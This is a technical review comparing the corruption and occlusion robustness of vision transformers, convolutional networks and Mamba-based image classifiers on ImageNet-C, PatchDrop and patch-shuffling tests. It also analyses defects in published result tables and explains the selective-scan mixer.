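ConvNeXt-B is also two points more accurate on clean images (83.8% against 81.8%), so it is unclear which model is more robust to noise. Gaussian noise lowers DeiT-B's accuracy by 16.9 points and ConvNeXt-B's by 18.3, which makes DeiT-B slightly more robust by that measure. A small gain in clean accuracy can also accompany a much larger gain under noise. From DeiT-S to DeiT-B, accuracy rises by 1.9 points on clean images and 7.7 under Gaussian noise. At that rate, DeiT-B would be about seven points more accurate under Gaussian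 noise than a ConvNeXt with the same clean accuracy. This probably overstates DeiT-B's advantage, because DeiT-B is four times as large as DeiT-S. The lead on glass blur remains under any of these adjustments.

FAN-B-ViT is a closer match for ConvNeXt-B, with 83.6% clean accuracy and 54 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B's 89 million. It leads by 10.5 points on glass blur and about five on the other blurs, but by only 0.5 to 2.5 points on the three standard kinds of noise. It trails by 1.5 points on frost. FAN also has its own channel step, so these leads can't all be credited to attention between tokens.

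*Family Matters* (2025), a more recent benchmark, compares seven networks that keep adapting to a stream of ImageNet-C images, using training signals from partly masked copies. When the masks hide patches, the ConvNeXts again group with the ViTs, and both have much lower error than the older convolutional networks. This gap is larger than the differences between corruptions. When the masks hide low frequencies, the two ConvNeXts' accuracy falls almost to chance from defocus blur onwards, while ViT-L/16 stays accurate. This may reflect failed adaptation more than sensitivity to blur, since the damage carries over from one corruption to the next.

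### Other defects in the table

The table has two rows for DeiT-B. The figures above come from the first, which averages 62.7%. The second averages 59.7% and is probably a copying error, because it matches the row for another network, ViT-B, in 14 of 16 columns after rounding. Tian and colleagues' average of 62.1% for DeiT-B also supports the first row. Using the second row would change the comparison with ConvNeXt-B considerably, putting DeiT-B 10.6 points behind on Gaussian noise and 10.8 ahead on glass blur.

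The paper also gives two averages for ConvNeXt-B, 63.6% in the appendix and 61.7% in the main results. The individual entries average 63.5%, and 61.7% is also the figure for the smaller ConvNeXt-S, which suggests another copying error. As a result, DeiT-B is a point ahead of ConvNeXt-B in the main results but slightly behind it in the detailed figures.

Some rows can't be used to compare individual corruptions. For MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0 and PVT-V2-B0, several values seem to have shifted one column to the left, so what looks like the brightness score appears under pixelation. ResNet-101 is listed at 53.6% on brightness and 66.2% on snow, which is very unlikely because brightness scores are well above snow scores in every intact row.

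The table also leaves out zoom blur and elastic distortion, so it covers only 13 of the standard 15 corruptions.

### Early convolution in FAN

FAN-Hybrid, which uses convolution in its first two stages, has a similar average score to FAN-ViT, but it is consistently better on some corruptions and worse on others. The table gives FAN-Hybrid's accuracy minus FAN-ViT's.

| Size | Three standard noises | Glass blur | Pixelation | Contrast |
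| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | 1.1 | −3.1 | −8.8 | −0.8 |
| Small | 3.5 | −1.1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Base | 1.4 | −2.5 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Large | 3.2 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −0.1 |

On Gaussian noise, the small hybrid is 65.6% accurate and the small ViT 62.1%. The hybrid is ahead on all four kinds of noise at all four sizes, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its clean accuracy is also 0.3 to 1.1 points higher, which may explain some of the difference. On motion, defocus and Gaussian blur, the small hybrid is behind the small ViT by 0.6 points or less.

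Replacing attention with convolution in the early stages did not make noise more harmful, as it should have if attention were the better noise filter at every depth. The result fits better with Park and Kim's measurements, in which early attention layers strengthened high frequencies and only later ones weakened them.

The hybrid's weakness on pixelation may come from its finer first grid, where the edges of the enlarged pixels take up more of each small patch. Convolution itself probably isn't the cause. When Tian and colleagues added a depthwise convolution to DeiT-S's channel MLP, error on pixelation fell by 6.2 points, more than on any other corruption. Letting the 16-pixel patches overlap by one pixel on each side cut it by 5.0 points.

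### ViT and BiT

Paul and Chen also report errors on each corruption for the pair discussed earlier, ViT-L/16 and the BiT with 388 million parameters. Their figures are internally consistent, since dividing the raw errors by AlexNet's reproduces the published mCE for both networks. Averaged over the five severities, ViT-L/16's lead over BiT is largest on glass blur (21.9 points) and elastic distortion (16.3), and smallest on contrast (1.9). Its leads on the three kinds of noise are between 9.4 and 10.8 points.

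The next table averages the leads over the 13 corruptions that both sources cover.

| Attention network and convolutional network | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S and ResNet-50 | 15.6 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-B | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| FAN-B-ViT and ConvNeXt-B | 1.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/16 and BiT | 10.0 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |

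The lead is larger on noise than on blur only in the comparison with ResNet-50, and that row has the faulty average. Benz and colleagues also found that ViT's advantage was larger on zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise.

Strong noise removes most of ViT-L/16's lead over BiT. At the highest severity, ViT-L/16 is only 3 to 4 points ahead on noise, but 20 points ahead on glass blur. The smaller ViT-B/16 does worse on noise than all five BiT networks at this severity. One of these BiT networks, with 217 million parameters, has the same published clean accuracy as ViT-B/16 (84.0%).

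| Highest severity | BiT | ViT-B/16 | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 36.0 | 23.3 | −12.7 |
| Impulse noise | 37.6 | 25.4 | −12.2 |
| Contrast | 21.4 | 12.9 | −8.5 |
| Defocus blur | 31.6 | 31.7 | 0.1 |
| Glass blur | 16.7 | 28.8 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 30.4 | 43.4 | 12.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 22.4 | 41.9 | 19.5 |

In Paul and Chen's results, ViT does not do consistently better on contrast or noise, though they name only contrast as an exception.

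The weakness on contrast probably comes from training. ViT-L/16 classifies 56.4% of low-contrast images correctly and DeiT-B 68.2%, although ViT-L/16 is over three points more accurate on clean images. Both use plain global attention, but DeiT's training augmentation includes contrast changes, which would help it on this corruption.

### Noise and blur under the low-pass account

The low-pass account doesn't explain well why attention networks do better on some corruptions than others. It predicts the largest leads on noise, but in most of these comparisons the largest leads are on blur. The results fit better with a different version of the account, that if attention makes a network rely on coarse patterns, the network should lose less accuracy when blur removes the fine ones. This is consistent with the results for FAN-B-ViT and ViT-L/16, but it doesn't explain why glass blur is the only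 blur on which DeiT-B leads ConvNeXt-B.

Unlike the other blurs, glass blur also moves pixels around within a small neighbourhood. Elastic distortion displaces parts of the image too, and ViT-L/16 leads most on these two corruptions. CycleMLP-S, which has no attention, also trailed DeiT-S on both. Tolerance of small displacements may therefore be a more consistent strength of these transformers than tolerance of noise. This tolerance of displacement may not come from attention, since a 16-pixel patch can absorb a shift of a few pixels before the first attention layer.

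Paul and Chen's Fourier test also weakens the link between convolution and sensitivity to high frequencies. They added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 images and recorded the error at each frequency. ResNet-50 did badly at high frequencies. Its error was above 63.6% for the worst 5% of patterns, compared with 24.9% for BiT, which is also convolutional, and 15.1% for ViT-L/16. Paul and Chen suggest that BiT did better than ResNet-50 because it is wider and was pretrained on more images.

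None of these pairs differs only in the mixer. ConvFormer and CAFormer come much closer, but their published ImageNet-C results are averages across corruptions. Testing the released networks on each corruption separately would show whether attention's advantage of one to two points at equal clean accuracy comes from noise, blur or something else.

### Noise and the first layers

ResNet-50's weakness on noise may have more to do with its first layers than with its mixer. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) examined the max pooling near the start of ResNet-50, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Suppose nine equal values each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.33, but their maximum is about 1.5 too high on average because it selects the value the noise raised most.

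Kim and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's max pooling layer with average pooling and trained the network on five small datasets of pets, birds, cars, aircraft and everyday objects. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose on all five, by 0.7 to 15.8 points. The largest gain is about the size of DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise. ConvNeXt has no max pooling, which could be one reason it performs about as well as DeiT-B. The effect may be smaller on ImageNet with DeiT's augmentation.

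They also tested 1,174 published networks on ImageNet with Gaussian noise and concluded that larger patches make ViTs more robust. The evidence for this is weak because they measured how many places a network rises in the ranking once noise is added. A ViT-B with 32-pixel patches rises 506 places and one with 16-pixel patches rises 375. But the first starts much lower, and the two lose almost the same amount of accuracy to noise (16.5 and 16.9 points). With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the network with larger patches loses more (15.4 against 13.3 points).

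Resolution has a clearer effect. Increasing the same ViT-B's input resolution from 224 to 384 pixels raised clean accuracy from 79.2% to 81.1% but lowered accuracy under noise from 62.2% to 60.2%.

The constants that rescale pixel values before the first layer can also affect accuracy under noise. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP ViTs on the pet images and changed only these constants. Dividing by 0.5 instead of CLIP's usual 0.26 to 0.28 raised accuracy under noise by 6 to 22 points, but by only about a point for two ViTs with ordinary supervised pretraining. They attribute the gain in the CLIP models to a bound on the network's sensitivity, which is 1.91 times higher with CLIP's constants. The bound doesn't fully explain the gain, because the constants scale the image's own contrasts by the same factor as the noise.

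## Occlusion, dropped patches and shuffled patches

The idea that attention lets a network ignore damaged parts of an image rests mainly on tests that black out patches, not on ImageNet-C. Early vision transformers beat ResNet-50 by far more in these tests than under noise or blur. Much of that gap comes from how ResNet-50 reacts to black squares, and some newer convolutional networks do about as well as a plain ViT.

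### How the tests work

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* introduced PatchDrop, the usual version of the test, which blacks out some of the 196 patches that a standard ViT would use, either at random or from the foreground or background. PatchDrop finds the foreground using the attention of DINO, a ViT trained without labels, and drops the patches that hold a chosen share of its information. Half of this information may be in only a tenth of the pixels, so dropping half the foreground can remove much less of the image than dropping half the patches at random. Patch shuffling cuts the image into squares and rearranges them, keeping every pixel.

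Most ImageNet-C corruptions damage nearly every token to some degree and leave the layout mostly intact. PatchDrop destroys some tokens completely and leaves the rest clean, which gives attention something to choose between. Suppose half the tokens are black, and an attention head gives each visible token a score of 3 and each black token a score of 0. The black tokens then receive a total weight of

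$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{3}} = 4.7\%,$$

whereas a plain average would give them 50%. Gaussian noise leaves no clean tokens for the head to prefer. The low scores for black tokens also don't follow from the attention formula. The network has to learn them.

### The gap to ResNet-50

The 2021 experiments tested DeiT, ViT and T2T (a ViT that builds its tokens by merging neighbouring ones) on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With half the patches dropped at random, DeiT-S classified 70% of images correctly, while ResNet-50 classified 0.1% correctly, which is chance level. DeiT-B still reached 37% with 90% of the patches dropped. RegNetY, a stronger convolutional family, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but much worse than even the smallest DeiT.

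*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* attributes the gap to flexible attention, because the later layers of DeiT-B attended mostly to the visible patches. DeiT-B's final features also changed less when half the patches were dropped, correlating at 0.77 with those of the original image, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50. These measurements are consistent with the explanation but don't test it, since a network that no longer recognizes an image will produce different features for it anyway.

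Two other experiments in the same paper together suggest that ResNet-50's trouble with missing patches starts in its early layers. One shrank the whole image to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black frame. Nothing covered the object, yet ResNet-50's accuracy was only 5.4%, against 62.9% for DeiT-S. The other set random features inside ResNet-50 to zero. Removing a quarter of them before the first of the four stages lowered accuracy to 0.1%, but removing three quarters just before the final average left it at 73.6%, so ResNet-50 can evidently manage without most of its final features.

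### Masking artifacts in CNNs

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out image patches and examined ResNet-50's predictions. These shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, because the network was responding to the pattern of the mask. With a quarter of the image masked, most predictions had little to do with the original object.

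A ViT-S kept making sensible predictions, but its test was easier because Jain and colleagues removed its tokens instead of blacking out patches. A ViT can process 98 tokens as readily as 196, while a convolution needs a value at every position. They trained both ViT-S and ResNet-50 with only random crops and flips, so CutMix or random erasing can't explain ViT-S's sensible predictions. When they retrained both with half the patches missing, ResNet-50 kept its original predictions much more often and ViT-S barely changed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also relies on ViTs' ability to process fewer tokens to study which parts of an image a model uses.

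Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduce the effect of masked regions on a CNN without retraining it. Before each convolution, their method fills the edge of a masked region with the average of the neighbouring visible values, which removes the sharp black border. It also tracks which outputs still depend only on masked input and sets them to zero. Any output that draws on at least one visible value counts as visible, so an isolated 16-pixel masked region disappears within the first few layers.

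With this method, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy when half the patches were removed, about what DeiT-S achieved with black squares. The remaining patches therefore held enough information for ResNet-50 too. Balasubramanian and Feizi still found DeiT more robust overall.

They also noticed that blacking out random patches hurt ResNet-50 more than blacking out the same number of the most important patches. Important patches tend to lie together, so the mask looks less like a maze. The result is hard to explain if the main problem is missing information.

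### Newer networks and smaller squares

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, repeated the test with newer networks. VMamba uses state-space mixers, and MambaVision combines them with self-attention. The table gives accuracy with half the image dropped at random, in squares of four widths.

| Network | Clean | 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 1 pixel |
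| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.2 | 70.1 | 23.9 | 5.2 | 26.1 |
| Swin-T | 97.2 | 91.1 | 85.4 | 41.6 | 18.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8 | 88.8 | 58.1 | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| ViT-B | 97.5 | 89.2 | 40.0 | 15.2 | 43.3 |
| Swin-B | 97.6 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 69.1 | 31.1 |
| VMamba-B | 98.0 | 90.9 | 58.3 | 11.6 | 42.1 |
| MambaVision-B | 97.6 | 78.9 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 27.9 |

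The published tables are labelled as covering drop rates from 10% to 90%, but they have ten rows instead of nine. The first row is nearly identical for every square size, so it must be clean accuracy, and the sixth row is the one for 50%.

Clean accuracy is near 97% because the images are easy. Malik and colleagues followed the procedure in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which uses 5,000 validation images, five per class, that ResNet-50 and ViT-S both classify correctly. The scores are therefore closer to retention, the share of clean accuracy a model keeps, than to ordinary accuracy. The two sets of results agree well on retention, with DeiT-S keeping about 88% of its clean accuracy in the 2021 test and ViT-S keeping 89% here.

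With 16-pixel squares, ConvNeXt-B matches ViT-B, so a network doesn't need attention to withstand the loss of half its patches. Image-wide attention also explains Swin's results poorly. Swin attends within small windows for most of its depth, yet it does better than ViT-B, and its lead grows to 34 points when 90% of the patches are missing (53.5% against 19.7%).

ViT-B does much worse with 8-pixel squares, which no longer match its own patches. Each 16-pixel patch contains four such squares, so the chance that all four survive is

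$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

Only about 12 of the 196 tokens stay intact, compared with 98 when the squares line up with the patches. Swin's patches are 4 pixels wide, so half of its tokens stay intact whether the squares are 16, 8 or 4 pixels wide. When the test drops single pixels, almost every Swin token is damaged, and Swin-B falls behind ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and VMamba-B.

Alignment doesn't explain everything, because ConvNeXt also starts with 4-pixel patches, yet with 4-pixel squares ConvNeXt-B reaches only 35.0%, compared with 69.1% for Swin-B. This is fairly good evidence that attention helps a network ignore tokens that are cleanly missing, although Swin and ConvNeXt differ in more than their mixers. Running the same test on ConvFormer and CAFormer would give a better-controlled comparison.

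*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* had already tried shifting the masks so that they cut across the patches. The DeiT models kept their large lead over ResNet-50, but ViT-L's accuracy dropped sharply. ViT-L is much larger than the other models and was trained with less augmentation, and the paper suggests both as possible reasons for the drop. Misalignment therefore matters less for the comparison with ResNet-50, because ResNet-50 does so badly that almost any network beats it.

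Malik and colleagues also removed a growing share of the pixels from successive patches along VMamba's scanning directions. VMamba and ConvNeXt did best and the plain ViTs did poorly. The small number of intact tokens may explain this too, because nearly every patch loses some pixels.

Dropping single pixels is the variant closest to ImageNet-C, since impulse noise also replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. ConvNeXt-B leads on this variant. In general, PatchDrop results predict corruption error poorly. For example, Swin-T beats ConvNeXt-T by 21 points with half the 16-pixel patches missing, but has an almost nine points worse normalized mCE in Yu and colleagues' 2022 table.

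### Training that resembles the test

CutMix and random erasing, which both cover part of a training image, are in the full DeiT recipe but not in conventional ResNet-50 training. DeiT has therefore been trained on corruptions similar to PatchDrop.

This practice helps CNNs. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) reports that a CNN trained with random erasing loses accuracy slowly under occlusion. Bai and colleagues tested a related attack that pastes up to four textured patches, chosen to fool the network, over at most 10% of the image. ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of the attacked images correctly, and DeiT-S classified 47.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAug raised it to 52.4%.

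The transformer DeiT-S also withstands dropped patches better, at every drop level, when trained with the mixing method in *MixPro* (2023). *PatchDropout* (2022) finds that ViTs are more robust to missing patches after training on incomplete images. Because training changes the result even when the architecture is fixed, a score on this test can't be credited to attention alone.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, came closer to separating the two effects. They trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without augmentations that remove parts of the image, and averaged five runs. The augmentations made both networks much more robust to masked patches, and pretraining the networks to reconstruct hidden patches helped even more. ViT-S still lost accuracy more slowly than ResNet-50, which Li and colleagues attribute to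 the greater freedom of self-attention. The two architectures also differ in other ways, so this explanation has the same weakness as the early comparisons on ImageNet-C.

### Patches from other images and natural occlusion

*Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) replaced image patches with pieces of other photographs, which is closer to real occlusion than a grid of black squares. It compared Swin with ConvNeXt at two sizes. The two models in each pair have similar size, computation and clean accuracy, and their usual training recipes already include CutMix and random erasing. Swin lost much less accuracy than ConvNeXt, and its lead grew with the number of replaced patches.

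Lee and colleagues then trained both networks on images with such patches mixed in, weighting the labels by each image's share of the mix. ConvNeXt caught up with the original Swin on this test, while Swin hardly changed. They concluded that the training gives CNNs an ability that transformers already have. The result also means that a CNN can learn to ignore irrelevant patches without changing its mixer.

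Swin has no consistent advantage on more natural occlusion. The table covers three datasets. SMD pastes cut-out objects over ImageNet photographs, NVD uses simulated scenes, and ROD has real photographs of household objects behind wooden blocks or cardboard. SMD scores count only the top guess, while NVD and ROD scores count the top five.

| Network | SMD | NVD | ROD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.6 | 25.4 | 40.4 |
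| ConvNeXt-T, Patch Mixing | 48.9 | 26.1 | 42.6 |
| Swin-T | 56.5 | 18.4 | 41.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49.4 | 21.9 | 48.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S, Patch Mixing | 50.1 | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| Swin-S | 60.4 | 20.5 | 44.3 |

Swin beats ConvNeXt by 9 to 11 points on SMD, trails it on NVD, and leads at one model size but trails at the other on ROD. ROD has only 12 occluded photographs of each of 40-odd objects, so Swin-T's 1.5-point lead there is about seven images. Patch Mixing improves ConvNeXt by only about a point on SMD, even though it closes the gap on pasted patches. Lee and colleagues argue that networks that are better at ignoring foreign patches also handle natural occlusion better, but only the SMD results support this.

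### What shuffling measures

A plain ViT learns about layout from position embeddings, learned vectors that it adds to the tokens to mark where each patch came from. Without them, self-attention treats the tokens as an unordered set. If the matrix $P$ rearranges the tokens, then

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(PQ)(PK)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)PV = P\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

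so the outputs are the same vectors in a new order. The channel MLP and a final average don't depend on order either. Such a network makes the same prediction however someone rearranges its patches, and so would one with identity mixers in place of attention. High accuracy on shuffled patches therefore shows that a network makes little use of layout, which is different from being robust to corruption.

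In the 2021 experiments, DeiT kept more accuracy than CNNs on shuffled images. Its accuracy was highest when the shuffled pieces matched its own patches exactly, and shuffling affected a version without position information even less. Malik and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for ViT.

| Pieces | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | VMamba-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
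| 16 | 67.1 | 93.1 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| 64 | 10.9 | 69.4 | 55.5 | 80.1 | 80.8 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 21.1 | 22.5 |

ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B at every level. Alignment may again be part of the reason. Cutting the image into 64 pieces makes each one 28 pixels wide, and cutting it into 256 makes each one 14 pixels wide, and neither width is a multiple of 16. In Lee and colleagues' tests, training with Patch Mixing raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on finely shuffled images by more than 20 points, to about the level of Swin.

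VMamba-B does best in the table and still leads the other base-size networks at 256 pieces, but it loses three quarters of its accuracy there. This is consistent with Du, Li and Xu's description of VMamba as highly sensitive to spatial information in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024). Du and colleagues also found that VMamba suffers more when the same amount of damage is spread over more patches. Similarly, in Malik and colleagues' patch-drop tests, VMamba-B's accuracy falls from 90.9% to 11.6% as the squares shrink from 16 pixels to 4.

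Ignoring layout could even hurt a model under corruption, because noise and blur damage texture but leave the arrangement of an object's parts mostly intact. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) found that ViTs score far above chance on images whose patches have been rearranged until people can no longer recognize the object. A ViT-B/16 trained on such images with their original labels became less robust, which suggests that relying more heavily on the cues that survive shuffling makes a transformer easier to disrupt.

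## State-space mixers in Mamba vision models

VMamba is about as robust to shuffled patches as Swin, although it has no self-attention. Like global attention, its mixer, the selective scan, covers the whole image and uses weights that depend on the image, but it computes those weights differently. ImageNet-C results for networks with this mixer therefore help show whether global reach and image-dependent weights are enough for robustness, or whether attention contributes something more.

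### The selective scan

The scan visits the tokens in order and keeps a running summary of them, called the state. The underlying equations describe a state $h$ that changes continuously as an input $x$ arrives:

$$h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t).$$

$A$ controls how fast the state fades, $B$ how strongly the input enters it, and $C$ how the output $y$ depends on it. An image supplies separate tokens instead of a continuous signal, so the network treats each token as an input that stays constant for a time $\Delta$. Solving the equation over that time gives the discrete version, which Du and colleagues write as

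$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t,$$

$$\bar{A} = e^{\Delta A}, \qquad \bar{B} = (\Delta A)^{-1}(e^{\Delta A} - I)\,\Delta B.$$

In older state-space models, all these parameters stay the same for every input. Mamba, which came from language modelling, computes $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ from the tokens and keeps only $A$ fixed. This makes the scan selective.

In a small example, the state is a single number, $A = -1$ and $B = C = 1$. With $\Delta = 0.69$, both $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ equal 0.5, so each new state is the average of the old state and the new token. The state starts at 0, the clean tokens are (1, 1, 1), and noise changes the first token to 3.

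| Tokens | $\Delta$ at the first token | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.69 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.88 |
| Noisy | 0.69 | 1.50, 1.25, 1.13 |
| Noisy | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.65, 0.83 |
| Noisy | 2.30 | 2.70, 1.85, 1.43 |

With the same $\Delta$ for every token, the noise adds 1.0 to the first output, 0.5 to the second and 0.25 to the third. Selection can reduce or increase this error. If the network gives the noisy token a small $\Delta$, the token barely changes the state, but if the noise itself raises $\Delta$, the token overwrites the state and the error at the third output more than doubles. Self-attention has the same weakness, since a noise spike can raise a token's attention weight.

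### Four scan directions

A single scan passes information only forwards, so the first token receives no information from the others. *VMamba* (2024) solves this by scanning along the rows, along the columns, and along both paths in reverse, then merging the four outputs. In the example, a reverse scan reaches the noisy token last, so the noise doesn't affect the other two tokens. Adding the forward and reverse outputs gives errors of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.25.

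Nearby tokens can still be far apart on every scan path. On a 14 × 14 grid, a token and its lower-right neighbour are 15 steps apart whether the scan follows rows or columns. *2DMamba* (2024) gives a similar example, in which opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid are eight steps apart in a single scan. Scanning the rows and then scanning the results down the columns reduces this to four steps. If half the state remains after each step, the first corner's contribution to the state at the opposite corner rises from 0.4% to 6% of its original value.

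Fixed paths also make the mixer sensitive to orientation. *Partial Ring Scan* (2026) notes that rotating an image changes which tokens are adjacent on the path, though ImageNet-C does not include rotation.

### Between attention and convolution

Writing out the recurrence gives the weight that token $i$ puts on an earlier token $j$:

$$m_{ij} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\right) \bar{B}_j.$$

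$C_i$ acts somewhat like a query and $\bar{B}_j$ like a key. Unlike softmax weights, these weights don't have to be positive or sum to one. They also depend on every token between $j$ and $i$, which has no counterpart in attention. If noise gives the second token a $\Delta$ of 2.30, only 10% of the first token's contribution remains after that step, instead of 50%. Noise can therefore remove information from clean tokens as well as add errors.

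With $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ fixed, the scan becomes an ordinary convolution along the path, with kernel (0.5, 0.25, 0.125) in the example. Like convolution, the scan takes compute proportional to the number of tokens.

Du and colleagues argue that small errors accumulate in the state as the scan moves along. The fixed version of the example behaves differently. If a share $a$ of the state survives each step and the new token has weight $1 - a$, independent noise of variance $s^2$ in every token leaves the state with a variance of at most

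$$s^2 \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-a)^2 a^{2k} = s^2\,\frac{1-a}{1+a}.$$

Such a scan averages out noise, leaving a standard deviation of 58% of the original for $a = 0.5$ and 23% for $a = 0.9$, however long the path is. Errors could still build up through the image-dependent parameters or over many layers, but the recurrence alone doesn't imply that they will.

### VMamba and Vim on ImageNet-C

Du and colleagues tested VMamba, whose four-stage layout resembles Swin's, and Vim, which keeps the layout of a plain ViT but replaces its blocks with Mamba blocks that scan in both directions. They call their ImageNet-C scores mCE, but these are raw errors. Their 41.2 for DeiT-S is close to the raw 42.8 in Bai and colleagues' results and far below the normalized 54.6. The small difference from 42.8 may arise because Du and colleagues count 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones.

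The last column below gives corruption error estimated from clean accuracy alone. The estimates are linearly interpolated between the three DeiT networks and extrapolated beyond DeiT-B where necessary.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Raw corruption error | Expected from clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Ti | 72.2 | 53.6 | |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 41.2 | |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 36.7 | |
| Vim-Ti | 76.1 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
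| Vim-Ti, overlapping patches | 78.3 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Vim-S | 80.5 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Vim-S, overlapping patches | 81.6 | 37.5 | 37.2 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 45.9 | 38.1 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 41.0 | 33.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 40.2 | 32.9 |
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 40.0 | 35.8 |
| VMamba-S | 83.5 | 35.5 | 32.9 |
| VMamba-B, first version | 83.2 | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| VMamba-B, second version | 83.7 | 35.0 | 32.4 |

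Vim is the most useful comparison for attention because its layout is close to DeiT's. All four Vim versions are within 0.7 points of the DeiT line. The scan made these networks somewhat more accurate overall, and their corruption error fell by about as much as that gain would predict. Vim and DeiT differ in more than the mixer, but the result suggests that a scan can replace attention in a ViT without making corruption error higher or lower than expected from the model's accuracy.

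Under corruption, VMamba beats Swin by 4.5 to 5.9 points, and VMamba-S is 4.7 points ahead of Swin-B at equal clean accuracy. Its lead over DeiT is much less clear. VMamba-T has a lower error than DeiT-S but a higher one than DeiT-B, which is much larger but slightly less accurate on clean images. Swin's small patches and lack of early convolution make it unusually weak under corruption, so it is easy to beat here.

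### Why larger versions gain little

Corruption error falls by 4.5 points from VMamba-T to VMamba-S but barely falls further with VMamba-B. Du and colleagues see this as a weakness in how VMamba scales, but a simpler explanation is that clean accuracy also stops rising. The first VMamba-B, which they describe as a prototype, is less accurate than VMamba-S even on clean images. Relative to the DeiT line, both versions of VMamba-B do about as well as VMamba-S. Swin also gains only 0.8 points from small to base, and in Yu and colleagues' results neither ConvFormer nor CAFormer gained much from its last increase in size.

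Du and colleagues base their own explanation on adversarial attacks in which they hid the gradient of one parameter at a time from the attacker and measured VMamba's accuracy. Hiding the gradient of $B$ made every size more robust, by 4.4 points for VMamba-T and 8 to 11 points for the larger networks. Hiding the gradient of $\Delta$ helped VMamba-T but hurt the others. They concluded that the balance between these parameters changes with size. This may explain how well an attacker can find a harmful perturbation, but it does little to explain results on ImageNet-C, where corruptions such as noise and fog are generated without gradients.

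### Results by corruption type

Malik and colleagues included convolutional networks and reported each corruption separately. They divided each network's error by ResNet-50's, which gives a third scale, where ResNet-50 scores 100 and lower is better. The table shows their scores averaged over the 15 standard corruptions.

| Network | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
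| ConvNeXt-T | 50.6 | 80.7 | 75.1 | 68.3 | 69.9 |
| Swin-T | 70.2 | 89.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 | 81.3 |
| VMamba-T | 52.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 | 70.9 | 67.6 |
| MambaVision-T | 104.7 | 77.0 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49.3 | 71.9 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| Swin-S | 56.9 | 70.1 | 58.2 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| VMamba-S | 36.3 | 70.7 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 55.0 |
| MambaVision-S | 99.7 | 73.0 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 69.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 52.8 | 67.9 | 59.3 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
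| Swin-B | 53.7 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 82.1 | 68.0 |
| VMamba-B | 48.0 | 71.2 | 45.4 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| MambaVision-B | 88.0 | 68.8 | 43.4 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| ViT-B | 29.5 | 48.9 | 40.9 | 51.0 | 43.4 |

ViT-B does best by a wide margin, but it is the only one of these networks with ImageNet-21K pretraining.

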